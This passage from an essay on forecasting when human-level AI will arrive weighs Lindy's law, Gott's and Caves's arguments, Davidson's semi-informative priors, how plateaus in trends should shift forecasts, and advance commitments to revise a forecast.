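The figure is less solid than it looks, partly because Alexander also words the rule as a claim about the average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, works out what follows if the expected remaining time is proportional to the age. If the two are equal, the chance of ending within x years becomes 1 − (T/(T + x))². For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of ending within two years is then 40%, and the median remaining time is just under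 three years. (Under the 22% version, a few extremely long survivals make the average infinite.)

The estimate also depends on the starting year, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began with modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance of it ending within two years is 11%. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the chance is about 50%.

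In a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves showed that Gott's argument works only for something whose age the observer doesn't know. About half of dogs picked without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a fourteen-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching twenty-eight. Once the observer knows the age, the forecast depends on prior beliefs about how long such things last. Only one prior gives Gott's formula, and it makes the probability of a total duration proportional to one over its square, so no length of time is more typical than any other.

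Caves tried to get Gott to bet on the rule. In 1999 he found six dogs over ten years old in his department and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, before any could have doubled its age.

Caves still recommends the rule for a process with no identifiable time scale, but AI has several. Companies need a few years to build data centres and power stations, and investors will wait only a limited time for a profit. Alexander agrees that people who understand these time scales should use them instead of the rule, so he and Caves disagree less than it seems. The rule is best for answering somebody who claims that a plateau must be close but can't say why.

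### Counting from 1956 instead

Applying the same formula to the wait for human-level AI leads to nearly opposite advice. The field began in 1956, so the wait had lasted 70 years by 2026. The median estimate of the remaining wait is another 70 years, which puts human-level AI in 2096. In 1976, the same calculation would have given 1996. Each year without human-level AI adds one year to the past wait and another to the predicted wait, so the predicted date moves two years later, a slip rate of 2.

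Counting from 2019 gives an even chance that the trend will continue until 2033, but counting from 1956 gives only a 9% chance of human-level AI by then. Anyone who is sure that seven more years of the trend would bring human-level AI has to reject at least one of these estimates.

Gott's rule can greatly overestimate how much longer a long wait will last. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs hadn't won the World Series for a century, and they went on to win it in 2016. Caves calculated that the rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title, compared with a 3.5% chance if all 30 teams were equally likely to win each year.

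Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) examines the count from 1956 much more carefully. It begins with Laplace's rule of succession, in which each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After 64 years without success, the rule gives about a 20% chance of success in the next 16. The Lindy rule gives almost the same figure, 16/80.

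Davidson rejected the result because Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Dividing time into months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% chance for the first year with a much lower one, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. With a first-year chance of one in 300, the median wait was about 300 years at the start. After 64 years without success, the median remaining wait was about 360 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. The slip rate is still 2, but each failure changes the forecast proportionally much less, because the forecaster never expected quick success. Decades of failure therefore don't make AI look hopeless in Davidson's model, and a very low forecast has to come mainly from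 having thought AI extremely hard before anyone tried.

Davidson's model treats AGI research as a series of independent attempts, which he knows is a simplification. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, calls the model useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these, the yearly chance of building AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model.

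The amount of research done may also be a better measure than calendar years, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson estimated that the number of researchers was growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, the total amount of research ever done doubles in less than seven years. Applying the Lindy rule to research instead of time gives an even chance that the research still needed for AI is no more than the research already done, so the median wait is less than seven years instead of 70. The median wait would be the same next year, so the predicted date would move one year later, a slip rate of 1.

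Davidson considered this way of counting unreasonable because the forecaster would be just as confident about the following year even after a thousand years of ever-growing effort had failed. He preferred to treat each 1% increase in total research as a trial. That gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, while counting increases in computing power instead gave 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

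These figures deliberately leave out evidence of how close AI has come, which Davidson acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence. By 2026 that omission is hard to defend, because the count from 1956 treats a field whose programs can do many hours of skilled work the same as one whose best programs played draughts. Leaving out such evidence made more sense around 1980, when researchers had no good measure of their distance from the goal. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, applied a similar rule to a more suitable event, the moment when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress they needed.

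The count from 2019 is better justified for judging whether the trend will continue, because it uses a regularity that people have measured. But it gives no arrival date without an argument that the trend leads to human-level AI. It also stops being useful once a plateau begins, because the trend whose age it measured has ended. A forecaster who relied on it must then find another trend or fall back on something like Davidson's much longer wait.

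### How much did the date depend on the trend?

Let d be the probability that the arrival of human-level AI depends on the trend that has flattened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by a certain year if it doesn't depend on that trend, and a 10% chance if it does. After the plateau, the forecast should be

(1 − d) × 60% + d × 10%

The last column of the table assumes that the year in question is twenty years away and that the yearly chance is constant.

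| d | Chance of arrival by the chosen year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15 years |
| 0.2 | 50% | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 35% | 32 years |
| 0.7 | 25% | 48 years |
| 1 | 10% | 132 years |

A forecaster with a d of 0.2 can keep roughly the same date after a plateau, while one with a d of 0.7 should move it by decades, even if both have seen the same chart.

A forecaster who spent years presenting a rising curve as the main reason to expect AI soon can't reasonably choose a low d after a plateau, however tempting, because a low d implies that the curve never mattered much. Hans Moravec, however, could fairly keep his date when single processors stopped getting faster, because he had counted parallel operations all along.

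An outsider can also estimate d from how a forecaster reacts to fast progress. The AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates years earlier after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If a new measurement shows this speed-up has ended, the group should be willing to move them later by a similar amount. Someone who treats fast progress as strong evidence and slow progress as weak evidence is using two different values of d.

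New evidence can be a good reason to lower d. When reports of a slowdown in pre-training appeared in November 2024, OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models. A forecaster could point to these as a working alternative, which is a much better reason than trusting that an alternative will be found.

The apparent plateau may also be a measurement error. Suppose the forecaster with a d of 0.7 would give an 80% chance of arrival if it depended on the trend and the trend continued. The overall forecast is then 74% without a plateau and 25% with a real one. If there is an even chance that the apparent plateau is only a saturated benchmark, the forecaster should lower the forecast to about 50% without waiting for better tests.

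### Will a new method arrive in time?

Many sceptics think that large language models can't become AGI and that researchers will need a new paradigm, or basic approach. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that even needing a new paradigm wouldn't put AGI far in the future. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrived in 2017, nine years before he wrote. The Lindy rule takes the time already waited as the median time still to wait, so the median wait for an equally important paradigm is nine years. The rule also gives a 25% chance that one arrives within a third of that time, or three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

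He also expects little delay after the discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers to do so. If language models stopped improving, he thinks AI companies would spend a few confused months trying ideas they had neglected, and progress would then resume where it had stopped. In effect, he argues for a low d, since a plateau in language models would hardly change the date.

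The arrival of reasoning models supports him, because they took over almost as soon as gains from pre-training slowed. But his own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. His 25% is also the chance of finding another paradigm of a certain size, which might not be enough for AGI. If it had only an even chance of being enough, the chance of reaching AGI this way would be about 12%.

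A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, another essay about AI risk, makes a more basic objection, which amounts to a high d. The commenter argues that people expect AGI very soon only because language models have succeeded, so someone who thinks these models will fail has no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. The commenter also notes that neuroscience is already an old field.

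A related worry is that the easiest discoveries come first. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, so he regards the Lindy rule as an upper bound on the wait. But a plateau could drive away the investors who fund many of those researchers, just when the field most needed people to look for an alternative. The computers would still exist, which is an advantage over 1970, but it would be harder to pay for researchers and electricity.

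### Choosing in advance when to reconsider

Forecasters can avoid choosing d to suit themselves by saying beforehand what would change their minds. In mid-2025, a writer called Valentine proposed something like this in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, an online community where many people worry about AI. Valentine asked readers to reconsider their focus on AI catastrophe if the situation feels basically the same in January 2028, and compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level.

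Valentine suspects that part of the fear comes from old emotional pain, and predicts that in 2028 people will say AGI is taking a little longer than they thought but is still just around the corner. That would be a slip rate near 1, meaning the predicted date moves back about a year for each year that passes. A constant yearly chance of AGI arriving could also produce this slip, so the slip alone wouldn't support the psychological explanation.

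A stop-loss order works because everyone can see the price, but Valentine admits to not knowing how to define the post's first condition, "basically" the same. The second condition is that the evidence looks increasingly dire but no disaster has happened. Rapid progress would fail the first condition and could easily meet the second. METR's time horizons have grown so much since the post appeared that there may be nothing to reconsider under the first condition.

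One reader objected that 2028 was too early, because most people the reader knew with fairly short forecasts thought AGI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037. Reaching 2028 without AGI would barely contradict those forecasts, but it should still shift them somewhat. Someone who had given a 20% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 60% chance before 2036 should lower the second figure to 50% if AGI hasn't arrived by 2028.

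The same reader suggested that a better time to reconsider would be when companies can no longer scale up AI just by spending more and must wait for more chips to be made. Reconsidering then would test the cause of the trend, rather than only whether a date had passed. Valentine raises a further difficulty, that the *AI 2027* scenario might fail because people read it and changed course. Its defenders could then call the failure a success, unless they had said in advance what evidence would show that the warning made the difference.

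A usable commitment to revise a forecast would include a measurement, a threshold, a deadline and a new forecast. For example, a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 could promise to lower it to 25% if the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has recently risen by 14 points a year, rises by less than 5 points a year for two years. The forecaster could allow an exception for a new method, but only if it restored the old rate of growth within another year. The forecaster could also state how far the forecast would rise if growth sped up to 25 points a year. A forecaster who won't give these numbers may not know what the date depends on.
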